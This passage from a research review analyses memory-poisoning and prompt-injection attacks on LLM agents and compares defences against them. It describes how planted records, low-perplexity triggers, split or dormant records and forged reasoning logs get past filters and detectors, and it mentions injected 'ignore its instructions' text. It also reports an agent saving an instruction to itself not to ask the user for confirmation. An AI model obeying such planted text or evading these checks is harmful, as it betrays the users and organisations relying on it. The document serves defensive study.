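Multiplying the first two columns for PipePoison gives 71.7%, less than the final success rate of 73.4%. That would be impossible if each column were a rate conditional on the one before it. But the retrieval column counts every memory derived from the attacker's text, including those that lost the harmful part. Memories that kept the harmful part must have been retrieved at a higher rate than the rest.

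Getting the harmful part into memory was the main obstacle in this study. For every attack, the final rate was at least three quarters of the write rate, so the agent usually used the harmful part once it was stored. In *MemoryDojo*, most systems stored the text nearly every time, but the agent then ignored it in most later tasks. The two studies set different standards for a successful write, since *MemoryDojo* accepts fragments of the text. The attacks also have different goals, and it is probably easier to sway a recommendation the user has asked for than to make an agent send an unrelated email in the middle of another task.

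The coding agents Claude Code and Codex keep long-term instructions in text files. In an initial exploration, separate from their main experiment, Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make the agents overwrite these files with untrusted content. When the researchers inserted the attacker's text directly, it could influence both the current session and later ones. These agents may therefore be better at resisting attempts to change the files than at resisting malicious text already in them.

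PipePoison's text also worked on agents it was not prepared for. When both the framework and the memory system were new, the success rate was 63% to 64%, compared with 71% to 72% on combinations the attacker had practiced on. When the language model and embedding model were new as well, the rate was 58% to 64%. Preparing the text to a stricter standard raised success to 91% on an agent identical to the attacker's local copy, but lowered it to between 46% and 58% on others.

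### Whether more capable models resist better

The *MemPoison* benchmark tested ten models without any defense and measured how often the answer matched the attacker's target. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 54.7%, and GPT-5 the highest, 66.9%. Model size made no obvious difference, with rates of 63.6% for Qwen3-8B and 61.4% for Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger. GPT-5 was also the most accurate model without an attack. Across all ten models, accuracy without an attack had a weak positive correlation with vulnerability (about 0.36). Ten models are too few to establish that more accurate models are more vulnerable, but there is no sign that they are safer.

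Success rates depended more on the kind of attack than on the model. Averaged over the ten models, attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time when they used a single openly harmful record, 51.7% when they divided harmful content among several records, and 76.7% when they used a record that stayed dormant until a particular situation arose. Dividing the content makes an attack harder because the agent often needs to retrieve several pieces together.

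One possible reason capability doesn't help is that a model good at ignoring a suspicious instruction in a tool result may still obey it when it comes back as a memory. In *MemoryDojo*, GPT-5.4 mini followed the attacker's text immediately in 48% to 72% of runs, depending on the memory system, compared with 4% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In later tasks, Luna was affected more often than GPT-5.4 mini with four of the five memory systems. With Letta, for instance, the attack affected 46.3% of later tasks for Luna and 4.9% for GPT-5.4 mini.

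That comparison is weakened because the researchers revised the attacker's text against Luna, which would tend to raise Luna's rate, and because they changed the model that writes the memories along with the one that does the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash generally fell between the two models in that comparison. High retrieval rates often led to few harmful actions. GLM, for example, received planted text from Letta in every later task but acted on it in 15% of them.

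PipePoison's success rate varied only from 73% to 83% across five language models. In other papers, the largest differences between models don't track capability. In *Hidden in Memory*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored far fewer planted instructions than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the three are similarly capable. How developers train a model to treat requests inside documents therefore seems to matter more than its general ability.

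None of the studies in this section tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The newest models with separate results are GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, all smaller or cheaper versions in their families. The older results give no reason to assume that the strongest current models are immune, but they don't show how often the attacks would succeed against those models.

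### Attempts and demonstrations outside the laboratory

All the rates above apply only after the agent has read the attacker's text. Outside a laboratory, the attacker first has to get an agent to read it. If one agent in a hundred visits the attacker's page, an attack that succeeds 70% of the time after exposure will affect 0.7% of agents.

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported attempts to plant recommendations in the memories of AI assistants for profit, a practice it named "AI Recommendation Poisoning". *MemoryDojo* cites the report as evidence that the threat is real. The report is good evidence that attackers have a motive, but a count of attempts can't establish how often they succeed. An attempt succeeds only if the assistant saves the planted recommendation, retrieves it and then gives different advice.

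Gadgil and colleagues describe a real-world campaign, documented by the security company Snyk, in which malicious skills on ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons for agents, altered the files that store agents' personality and memories. An add-on that a user installs can change files directly, so the attackers didn't need to persuade a model.

Cisco demonstrated a similar weakness in Claude Code. A malicious software package altered the agent's global memory files and a setting that runs whenever the user submits a prompt, and the changes persisted across projects, sessions and restarts. Anthropic closed that route in version 2.1.50. Dash and colleagues also cite a 2025 case by the researcher Rehberger involving Gemini, and another by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, involving Amazon Bedrock.

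A demonstration shows that an attack can work on the version of a commercial product that the researchers tested, but it doesn't give a success rate, because researchers publish the attempt that worked. The trials on live products in *Hidden in Memory* come closer to giving one, but they used only attacks already known to work on the same models. To measure the rate in ordinary use, the companies that run these assistants would have to count how many users encountered the attack text, how many assistants saved it, and how many later answers it changed.

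## Why defences that inspect the prompt miss these attacks

Many defences check a request before the agent acts on it. The argument that they can't stop these attacks has three steps:

1. A prompt filter bases its decision on the text of the user's request.
2. These attacks leave that text exactly as the user typed it.
3. The filter therefore makes the same decision whether or not there is an attack.

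If D(q) = 1 means that the filter blocks request q, then

P(D(q) = 1 | attack) = P(D(q) = 1 | no attack).

These attacks don't change the user's prompt, so a filter that inspects only the prompt has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate on the same requests. This is true however good the filter is, even if it makes random choices. To stop half of the attacks, it would also have to block half of the same requests when nobody is attacking.

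A filter that reads only the user's prompt will miss an attack that leaves the prompt unchanged, so experiments can only test whether those two conditions hold. The first fails if the filter also reads documents or retrieved records. The second fails if the attacker has to put a trigger into the request, and it does not cover the text the attacker sends earlier to plant a record.

### Filters on an unchanged request

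A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds too surprising. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_i log p(token i | earlier tokens)).

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8. Adding a fifth token with a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity to 9.1. Perplexity can help detect attacks that add optimised strings to a prompt, because those strings often look like gibberish.

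RA-LLM makes several copies of the request, deletes random parts of each, and blocks the request if an LLM refuses to answer too many of the copies. This works against jailbreaks that depend on exact wording, since a deletion can remove the words that hide the harmful request.

Neither defence would flag a clinician's question about prescriptions, because the question reads as normal English and is still harmless with a few words missing.

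Mao and colleagues tested both defences against JailAgent, with agents running on Llama 3.1 70B. They also tested RA-LLM against BadChain, which needs a trigger in the request. The table shows the success rates of the attacks, as judged by humans.

| Attack | Defence | StrategyQA | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailAgent | None | 48.9% | 59.0% |
| JailAgent | Perplexity filter | 48.5% | 58.3% |
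| JailAgent | RA-LLM | 45.4% | 55.3% |
| BadChain | None | 44.5% | 56.2% |
| BadChain | RA-LLM | 38.4% | 51.7% |

On StrategyQA, the perplexity filter changed the result by only one question out of 229. The LLM judge counted two more successes with the filter than without it, so a difference this small is probably noise.

With RA-LLM in place, attacks succeeded eight fewer times on StrategyQA and 21 fewer times on MIMIC-III. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the defence's random deletions and consistency checks. But as they describe it, RA-LLM deletes words only from the copies it uses for checking, so a request that passes should reach the agent intact. The drop would then have to come from RA-LLM wrongly blocking harmless requests, or from chance. They don't report how many requests it blocked, which would show which explanation is right.

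RA-LLM lowered BadChain's success rate by 6.1 and 4.5 percentage points, and JailAgent's by 3.5 and 3.6. It was a weak defence against both attacks, so these results are poor evidence that leaving the prompt unchanged helped JailAgent much.

### When the request contains a trigger

AgentPoison does change the request, so a filter has something to detect. To make detection harder, the attack keeps the request's perplexity low by limiting its choice of trigger with a coherence loss, which is the logarithm of that perplexity under GPT-2. When Chen and colleagues removed this constraint, the perplexity of Agent-Driver's triggered requests rose from 14.8 to 36.6.

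Long requests also help the attacker, because perplexity is based on an average over all the tokens. The unlikely token that raised the perplexity of a four-token text from 2.8 to 9.1 would raise that of a similar 100-token text to only 3.0.

Chen and colleagues also tested rephrasing, in which an LLM rewords the whole request before the agent uses it. The table shows end-to-end success. The undefended figures are ranges across the four combinations of model and retriever, because Chen and colleagues don't specify which combination they used for the defended results.

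| Agent | No defence | Perplexity filter | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 55–60% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| ReAct on StrategyQA | 59–73% | 61.2% | 62.0% |
| EHRAgent | 54–69% | — | 17.0% |

The paper's main text covers only the first two agents and concludes that the attack is resilient to both defences. But an appendix reports that on EHRAgent, the rephrasing defence reduced retrieval success from at least 96.7% to 34.0% without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions.

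Another of their tests suggests why. When they reworded only the trigger and kept its meaning, EHRAgent still retrieved only planted records in 85.1% of cases. So rewording the trigger isn't enough to stop the attack. Rewriting the whole question probably works because the LLM drops the trigger, which for this agent is just two tokens unrelated to the question. The other agents' triggers are longer, and the LLM may be less likely to drop them.

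The StrategyQA figures need some caution because retrieval success was 94.4% when a defence rephrased the request, but never exceeded 67% without a defence. Rephrasing is unlikely to help the attacker that much, so the two sets of tests may have used different settings.

The perplexity filter does work on cruder attacks. GCG, which doesn't try to make its trigger readable, succeeded against Agent-Driver in 37% to 43% of tests without a defence and in 4.6% with the filter.

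Rephrasing would probably do little against attacks that need no inserted trigger. A planted record close in meaning to the question would usually stay close after rephrasing. If rephrasing removed the patient's ID, which MINJA relies on, the question would be useless.

### Defences that look for a changed task

Defences against goal hijacking that look for a new task should also miss the Criteria Attack, because it leaves the user's task in place.

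This argument is weaker than the first because it depends on what a defence has taught the model to do. If a model treated everything in an email only as material to classify, it would ignore a false definition of spam just as it would ignore an order to change the label. Experiments are needed to show whether real defences have this effect.

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that only add text to the developer's prompt. The "instruction" defence warns that malicious users may try to change the instructions and tells the model to focus on the email. The "reminder" defence tells the model not to follow commands in the text that comes next. The "sandwich" defence repeats the task after the email.

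The table shows how often three attacks flipped a correct spam label. The Combined attack fakes a finished answer, then tells the model to ignore its instructions and give the wrong label. The Topic Attack leads up to its command gradually through an invented conversation.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Instruction | Reminder | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Combined | 100% | 64.2% | 95.8% | 79.0% |
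| Qwen3-4B | Topic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | Criteria | 92.7% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Combined | 100% | 67.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Topic | 93.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 94.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Criteria | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The instruction defence weakened the Combined attack far more than the Criteria Attack, as expected from the argument. The difference is even clearer for Gemma-3-27B on film reviews, where it cut the Combined attack's success rate from 100% to 1.6%, while the Criteria Attack's rose from 93.9% to 94.4%.

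But the Topic Attack is also goal hijacking, and none of the three defences affected it with Qwen3-4B. An attack can therefore succeed despite a warning in the prompt for reasons unrelated to whether it changes the task.

StruQ and SecAlign are more demanding tests because they train the model itself. StruQ puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate, marked parts of the input and trains the model to follow only instructions in the trusted part. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to the same injected input to train the model to prefer the response that follows the legitimate instruction over the one that obeys the injected text.

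The table compares the Criteria Attack with whichever of the six goal-hijacking attacks did best in each case.

| Task | StruQ: Criteria | StruQ: best goal hijacking | SecAlign: Criteria | SecAlign: best goal hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 47.3% | 18.1% | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Film reviews | 56.1% | 11.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| Spam | 58.9% | 39.6% | 55.3% | 84.8% |

Under StruQ, the Criteria Attack was clearly the most successful on all three tasks. Under SecAlign, it clearly led only on film reviews. It tied with the Topic Attack on comments and did much worse than the Topic Attack on spam.

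SecAlign also seems to have reduced the Criteria Attack substantially on two tasks, where the attack succeeded 15% and 23% of the time. Without a defence, it succeeded 78% to 94% of the time on comments and reviews with Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. The exact reduction is unknown because the table of SecAlign results has no undefended rates for the same models. Liu and colleagues describe the attack as invisible to safety alignment, which is too strong for these two results.

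One possible reason for SecAlign's partial success is that the planted suffix includes a request to reason step by step, marked as an instruction, and the model was trained to ignore instructions in data. Liu and colleagues didn't test a version without this request.

They also tried a detector that reads the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next token. Its "Focus Score" measures how much of that attention goes to the original instruction. The Criteria Attack lowered the score on all three tasks, less than goal hijacking did but enough to distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones. An attack that keeps the task can therefore still affect a score designed to detect goal hijacking. Liu and colleagues show the spread of scores but give no detection rate, so it isn't clear how many false alarms a practical threshold would cause.

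None of these tests involved an agent with memory, and memory would pose a further problem for StruQ. HERMES copies its stored memories into the system prompt, which StruQ treats as trusted. A planted record would therefore look like an instruction from the developer, and a model trained to obey only trusted instructions might follow it more closely.

### Checking the attacker's own text

A filter is more likely to detect the attack when the attacker's text first arrives, because it can inspect the words the attacker added. MINJA's early queries contain false statements about where data is stored, and sleeper memory poisoning depends on a document containing a request for the agent to save something.

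Dong and colleagues used two GPT-4o detectors to screen queries for MINJA. The targeted detector looked for claims that one patient's data is stored under another's name, and the general detector flagged any query that might pose a risk.

| Agent and dataset | Attack queries flagged: targeted | Attack queries flagged: general | Ordinary queries flagged: general |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
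| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP, WebShop | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| QA agent, MMLU | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The general detector would be useless on MIMIC-III. If one query in 100 came from an attacker, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. On eICU, about 13% would be real, which might be tolerable if someone reviewed the alarms.

Dong and colleagues conclude that precise detectors don't generalise and general ones raise too many false alarms. Their targeted detector found nothing on WebShop because it was looking for misfiled patient data, and WebShop is a shopping task. This failure to generalise is less damaging than it sounds, since a developer normally protects one agent and can write a rule for it. The harder problem is anticipating the different excuses an attacker could invent for the switch. They also don't report the targeted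 detector's false alarms.

Even a low detection rate can expose a MINJA attacker, who has to ask many questions. The general detector flagged 39% of the attack queries on WebShop. If each of an attacker's 15 questions independently had that chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag would be 99.9%. The true figure is probably lower because the questions share much of their wording. But an operator who investigated accounts instead of only blocking single queries could still catch many attackers.

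Moderation models such as Llama Guard seem less suited to detecting MINJA, because they look for harmful content and MINJA's queries resemble routine notes about a database. However, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* points out that such defences have rarely been tested against MINJA.

The best evidence on text that arrives through documents and tool results comes from Dash and colleagues, who ran four prompt-injection defences on their memory-poisoning benchmark. PIGuard is a trained classifier, DataFilter and CommandSans are meant to remove injected commands from the text, and PromptArmor uses a 70-billion-parameter LLM to check the text. The last two columns separate attacks with recognisable signs from those that look legitimate.

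| Defence | Harmless text flagged | All attacks flagged | Recognisable signs | Legitimate-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 1.0% | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| CommandSans | 45.0% | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 0.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 53.3% | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% |

PromptArmor stopped two thirds of the attacks with almost no false alarms. DataFilter did worse than guessing, because it flagged harmless text more than twice as often as it flagged attacks.

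Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning and concluded that the remaining weakness is structural, although their results are more mixed than that suggests. PIGuard's detection of legitimate-looking attacks rose from 18.3% to 46.7%, but it also raised more false alarms (5.3%). CommandSans caught more attacks overall, and its false-alarm rate fell from 45.0% to 8.7%. PromptArmor got slightly worse. None of the three caught half of the legitimate-looking attacks. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) also reports that existing prompt-injection defences don't cover memory poisoning.

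An attacker who plants documents on web pages can keep trying because they don't risk losing an account, and a single successful write may be enough. If PromptArmor independently missed each of five planted documents 32% of the time, at least one would get past it in 86% of cases. Attackers can also split an attack across several records or use records that lie dormant. The *MemPoison* benchmark found that checks at the moment of writing sharply reduced attacks that used one openly harmful record, but were unreliable against split or dormant records.

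*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes how an attacker who can test text against the detector can search for new wordings that achieve the same goal but aren't blocked. It argues that no inspection of incoming text can guarantee safety when the attacker writes that text, and proposes checking whether each set of tool calls follows from the user's task, which the attacker can't rewrite. This check would help against a bank transfer unrelated to the task, but would help less against the Criteria Attack, where the user did ask for the email to be labelled.

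Prompt filters therefore miss these attacks when they inspect only the victim's request, provided that the attack leaves it unchanged. Filters that inspect the attacker's text when it arrives are unreliable, but the better ones stop enough attacks to be worth using alongside other defences.

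## Defences that check memory, reasoning and actions

A planted record has to enter memory, reach the model, influence its reasoning and lead to an action, and a defence can intervene at any of these points. For example, a hospital's LLM assistant reads an email from outside the hospital, which states that the pharmacy has a new address for reports. The address belongs to an attacker, but the assistant saves it. A week later, a clinician asks the assistant to email the monthly aspirin report to the pharmacy.

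### Provenance, separate memories and confirmation

A provenance label records where a memory came from. If the pharmacy record has the label "outside email", the agent can refuse to use it to choose a recipient. But genuine changes of address also arrive from outside, so an agent that follows this rule would keep using addresses that no longer work.

Labels fail if the attacker can forge them. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* proposes SENTINEL, a defence that gives each record a "taint" of 0 if it comes from the agent or the system, 0.4 if it comes from a tool or an outside source, and 1 if its source is unknown. FARMA, the attack that plants false records of completed safety checks, marks its records as the agent's own, so they get a 0. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, describes MemLineage, a system that adds a cryptographic signature to each record and tracks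 what the record was derived from. This should make labels much harder to forge, and no attack succeeded in a controlled test of the mechanism.

An accurate provenance label may not reveal that a stored memory is malicious. *Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) tested provenance tracking on a simulated shopping agent that remembers images. The attacker makes barely visible changes to a photo so that its embedding resembles a target concept, such as a furniture brand. The agent then retrieves the photo for a related request and recommends what the attacker wants. Tracking lowered the attack's success rate only from 82.3% to 79.8%. It checked whether an image had been altered after upload and whether its source had a suspicious history, but the attacker had altered the photo before uploading it in the normal way.

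Giving each user a separate memory would stop one user from attacking another with MINJA, but it wouldn't stop the pharmacy email, because the clinician's own assistant reads and saves it. It would also keep hospital staff from benefiting from questions the agent has solved for their colleagues, which is why *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* describes shared memory as necessary there.

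The agent could also ask the user to confirm each record before saving it. Users can usually spot a false claim about their own preferences, but the clinician may not know whether the pharmacy has changed its address. Frequent requests would also encourage people to approve everything. Asking only before a risky action, such as the first email to a new address, would interrupt the clinician less. The software would have to enforce this rule, since the agent in *The Memory Trap* saved an instruction to itself not to ask. None of these studies measured how well separate memories or user confirmation work.

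### MINJA against a memory already in use

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense* tests how well legitimate records crowd out planted ones by running MINJA on a medical-records agent with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker tried to make the agent answer questions about one patient, the victim, with another patient's data, using 50 wordings of the false claim. For each wording, the attacker sent two queries, and the researchers then asked how long the victim's last stay in intensive care was. The agent retrieved up to three records by edit distance.

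They repeated the test with six legitimate records already in memory, two of them about the victim.

| Legitimate records | Records retrieved | GPT-4o mini: injection | GPT-4o mini: attack | Llama 3.1 8B: injection | Llama 3.1 8B: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100% | 62% | 100% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 27% | 7% | about 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 50% | 20% | 94% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 100% | 38% | 98% | 27% |

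In the last two rows, the attacker sent four queries instead of two, but this made no significant difference when the agent retrieved three records. The researchers explain that a short question about the victim is closer in edit distance to other short questions about the victim than to queries containing a false claim. When the agent retrieved more records, it retrieved the planted ones again. With ten, GPT-4o mini may have received its entire memory (six legitimate records and four from the attacker), yet the attack still succeeded less often than with an empty memory. Legitimate examples therefore seem to help even when the agent also retrieves the planted ones.

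The re-test is good evidence that MINJA's published success rates depend on a nearly empty memory, but it used a weaker version of the attack. Every attack query still contained part of the false claim, whereas Dong and colleagues' attacker shortened the queries to normal questions. The re-test also used only one pair of patients and one final question.

They expect the attack to be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. That may be true for patients staff often ask about, but a newly admitted patient has no earlier records to protect against it.

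### Trust scores that decay with time

The same researchers built a defence that gives each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1 and adds only high-scoring records to memory. An LLM judges whether the agent's code is safe and relevant, and the system checks whether the answer is correct and looks for known poisoning phrases. The correctness check uses the dataset's answer key, which a working hospital wouldn't have.

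Trust then declines with age. A record with initial trust t and age a has an effective trust of

T = t · d(a),

where d starts at 1 and falls as the record gets older. The agent ignores records whose effective trust is below a threshold, and ranks the others by both trust and similarity to the request.

The researchers tested the defence against 101 attack queries. With GPT-4o mini, 23 candidate records reached the scoring stage. None scored above 0.4, so the system rejected them all, including the harmless ones, and the memory stayed empty.

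With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those accepted were poisoned. All 54 contained the marker word "Knowledge:", which the system's keyword check was supposed to look for.

No threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned records from the 28 legitimate ones accepted in the Gemini run, because they all scored exactly 1.0. Every rejected record scored 0.4 or less, so any threshold between those values would have produced the same memory. The researchers conclude that the threshold needs careful calibration, but the scores themselves also have to improve. The researchers suggest checking claims about patient IDs against a database that the agent can't change.

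Neither run tested decay properly, because one had no stored records and in the other all 82 records stayed above the threshold. Decay could even help the attacker in the pharmacy example, because the genuine address might be a year old and have lost much of its trust, while the false one is a week old.

### Screening what an assistant learns from email

*When Agents Remember Too Much* presents GhostWriter, an attack much like the pharmacy email that reaches a personal assistant through emails and calendar invitations. In tests of 16 scenarios on five memory agents with four models, the agents stored the attacker's content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behavior about 60% of the time. The PromptArmor detector flagged 85% of the messages worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as polite statements of fact.

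Their defence, AM-Sentry, uses an LLM to judge each memory before the agent saves it. The loosest of its three policies asks only whether the memory will be useful. The middle policy scores four properties from 0 to 1: the memory's future usefulness u, the reliability of the information r, how identifiable and trusted its origin is o, and how much its type resembles an instruction t. It then calculates

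U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o),

and saves the memory if U is above 0.4 and V, the measure of risk, is below 0.6.

The pharmacy record would pass. Contact information has a type score of 0.1 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so the risk V is 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. If the judge considers the address essential but unreliable, U is 0.6. An instruction from the same sender would have a V of 0.8 and fail. Plain facts have a type score of 0, so their V is 0 whoever sends them. This probably helps explain why the middle policy still admitted at least 70% of factually worded attacks with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

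Under the strictest policy, an LLM judge applies a seven-item checklist and rejects anything it classifies as potentially harmful. A second LLM then checks for signs that the attacker's text manipulated the judge. This policy admitted 15% of attacks on average with GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which had difficulty with the checklist.

AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them, removing those that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. With this screen added to the strictest policy, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded against the three stronger models, and 20% against Llama. The screen could catch the false pharmacy address because it contradicts the one already in memory, but it could also remove a genuine change of address for the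 same reason.

In tests, the defence reduced performance in ordinary use only slightly. The researchers simulated a five-day working week, including changed deadlines and contact details, then tested what the assistant remembered and whether it used the right tools. With the A-Mem memory system, the strict policy or the screen lowered the F1 score for answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models. The defence also needs extra LLM calls for each memory it saves or retrieves. A simulated week may contain few genuine updates from strangers, which are the messages a strict policy is most likely to block.

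### Checking attention and forged reasoning

A defence can also look for signs that a planted record has affected the model's reasoning. The Focus Score, which measures attention to the original instruction, still separated the Criteria Attack from clean inputs in tests by Liu and colleagues.

Wherever a model computes attention, the weights across its input add up to 1, so attention to planted criteria leaves less for everything else, including the instruction. But a long, honest document or a useful memory could have the same effect. The assistant has to pay attention to the stored pharmacy address to do its job, whether the address is real or false, so the score might hardly differ between the two. Computing the score also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services usually don't provide.

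SENTINEL looks instead for records that imitate the agent's own reasoning. Its main component, the Reasoning Guard, checks them before they enter memory. It calculates

F = 0.2(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

and rejects a record if F is above 0.5. The five signals are a mismatch between source and content, a claim to more earlier runs than the store contains, a high density of stock phrases, an implausibly perfect history, and a format typical of forged logs.

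SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate from 100% to 0% on the hospital agent with all three models, from 52% to 6% on the question-answering agent, and from 48% to 0% on the shopping agent. A-MemGuard, a defence that removes records that disagree with the majority, had no effect on the hospital agent because the records planted by FARMA were the majority. Removing the Reasoning Guard from SENTINEL brought FARMA's success rate on the hospital agent back to 100%, while removing any other layer made no difference.

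SENTINEL adds less than a millisecond per record and rejected none of 326 legitimate ones. But its margin for catching attacks is narrow. An initial FARMA record triggers the signals for stock phrases, perfect history and format. If each signal has its maximum value of 1, F is 0.6. Removing any one signal lowers F to 0.4, and the record passes. If the initial records get through, later ones give an accurate count of the records in memory, so the signal for exaggerated history may not fire.

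The Reasoning Guard would miss the pharmacy record because the record doesn't look like reasoning. It might catch a genuine hospital log that used a standard format and reported that 60 of 60 imports had passed every check.

### Planning again without a memory

CognitiveGuard, Qian's defence against poisoned images, tests whether a memory has an unusually large influence on the agent's plan. It also adds noise to each image a user uploads and has an image-generating model reconstruct it, which removes many of the attacker's fine changes. Adding noise and reconstructing the image alone lowered the attack's success rate from 82.3% to 45.2%.

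When the agent later retrieves memories, the system removes one at a time and makes the plan again. For each memory m, it calculates

RDS(m) = 1 − cos(E(P), E(P₋ₘ)),

where P is the original plan, P₋ₘ the plan made without m, and E an encoder that turns a plan into an embedding. It flags the memory if this divergence is above 0.7. An LLM also rates the memory's relevance to the request from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counts as suspicious.

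Together, the two stages lowered the attack's success rate to 8.3%, a relative reduction of 90%. This rate counts only recommendations that further checks traced to the poisoned memory, and some of those checks resemble the defence's own test. A broader measure, which counts every recommendation matching the attacker's goal, fell from 85.1% to 9.7%.

The system wrongly flagged 3.2% of harmless cases. Lowering the divergence threshold to 0.5 reduced successful attacks to 5.1% but raised false alarms to 12.4%. Raising it to 0.9 cut false alarms to 0.9% but let 28.5% of attacks succeed. On healthcare requests, for which Qian had not calibrated the system, 18.5% of attacks succeeded and false alarms reached 8.2%. Recalibration lowered these rates to 9.7% and 3.5%.

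Checking five memories one after another adds about 6.5 seconds to a request, or 1.8 seconds if the checks run in parallel. A version with a smaller model and three memories adds 1.5 seconds, but 12.1% of attacks succeed against it.

In the pharmacy example, the two plans would be almost identical except for the address, so their divergence would be close to zero. The 0.7 threshold corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.3, and even plans that recommend different desks would usually be more similar than that. The check's success against attacks that promote one brand over another is therefore surprising. The check could also flag useful memories, such as a food allergy, which should change a meal plan a great deal.

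Removing memories one at a time can also fail when two planted records support the same false conclusion, because removing either leaves the other in place and the plan may not change. An attacker could end up with several such records without extra effort. Leong found that four of nine models saved the same malicious document under several entries in all or nearly all undefended runs.

### Removing access to memory

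Leong compared defences at different layers against the same attack on nine open-weight models. The document store contained a fake compliance memo requiring the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside auditor, whose address belonged to the attacker. The agent saved this rule in one session, did unrelated tasks in two more, and was then asked to review its stored policies and draft a status email. The attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker.

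Each row in the table covers 360 attack runs, for a total of 2,520. The last column leaves out two models whose results changed when Leong repeated some of the tests.

| What the defence checks or changes | Defence | Success, nine models | Success, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| User's request | Relevance filter | 88.9% | 100% |
| User's request | Injection classifier | 88.9% | 100% |
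| Retrieved documents | Injection classifier | 88.9% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents | Small LLM judge | 88.9% | 100% |
| System prompt | Security rules | 77.8% | 100% |
| Available tools | No memory recall | 11.1% | 0% |

The filters checked only the user's request, so they missed the memo. The two defences that read retrieved documents classified it as a legitimate policy. Their failure seems to come from the detectors themselves rather than their placement. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each detected the memo in all 50 trials, with no false alarms on ten harmless documents. Leong didn't run these models as a defence inside the agent.

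The security rules told the agent never to send email to an address the user hadn't supplied in the current session. They stopped the attack on only one model, and a later test did not reproduce that model's result without the defence. In another experiment, GPT-5.1 followed a similar rule in all 50 runs, while GPT-4.1 mini followed it in none of its 50. If the hospital assistant followed such a rule, it would not send the report to the attacker, but the clinician would have to type the pharmacy's address in each session.

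Removing the tool that reads stored memories worked on eight of the nine models. The exception, QwQ-32B, accounts for the whole 11.1%. It never sent the email when it could recall the rule. When it couldn't, it searched the document store, found the original memo, and always sent the email as a result. This reversal did not recur after Leong restarted the system, so it isn't a stable property of that model.

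The bypass did recur on other models. With the recall tool removed, the attack succeeded in 39 of 40 runs on Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 on gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 on GLM-5. On GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 74.7% of runs when the recall tool was removed only from the last session, and in none when document search was removed too. A bug in the memory tool affected the GPT-5.1 runs, so the exact rate is uncertain, but every success involved a new document search. When the recall tool stayed available but returned nothing, GPT-5.1 didn't search the documents and the attack always failed.

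Leong reports that when there was no attack, agents without recall still attempted the harmless email in every run. But that task didn't require memory, so the result doesn't measure what users would lose without recall. During the attack, Qwen2.5-72B stopped without attempting the email in all 40 runs, while GLM-4.7-Flash invented a forwarding rule and used a harmless address. A hospital assistant that invented a rule like this could send patient data to an address nobody had chosen.

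A less drastic defence lets the agent recall memories but removes from them any email address that isn't in the user's current message, along with instructions about where to send things. It reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on three models. However, it would remove the genuine pharmacy address as well as the false one, and it doesn't check what the agent finds by searching documents.

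Monitoring the sequence of actions is also difficult, because a legitimate request might look suspicious. The clinician, for example, asked the agent to read a memory and then send an email. In related work that Leong cites, detectors based on action sequences raised false alarms on 25% to 58% of harmless cases, depending on the model.

A defence can also appear to work because the attack would have failed on the test task anyway. Without any defence, GPT-5.4 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs when the user asked for a draft and supplied no content. When the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, it included the attacker in all 20 runs.

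### Attackers who know the defence

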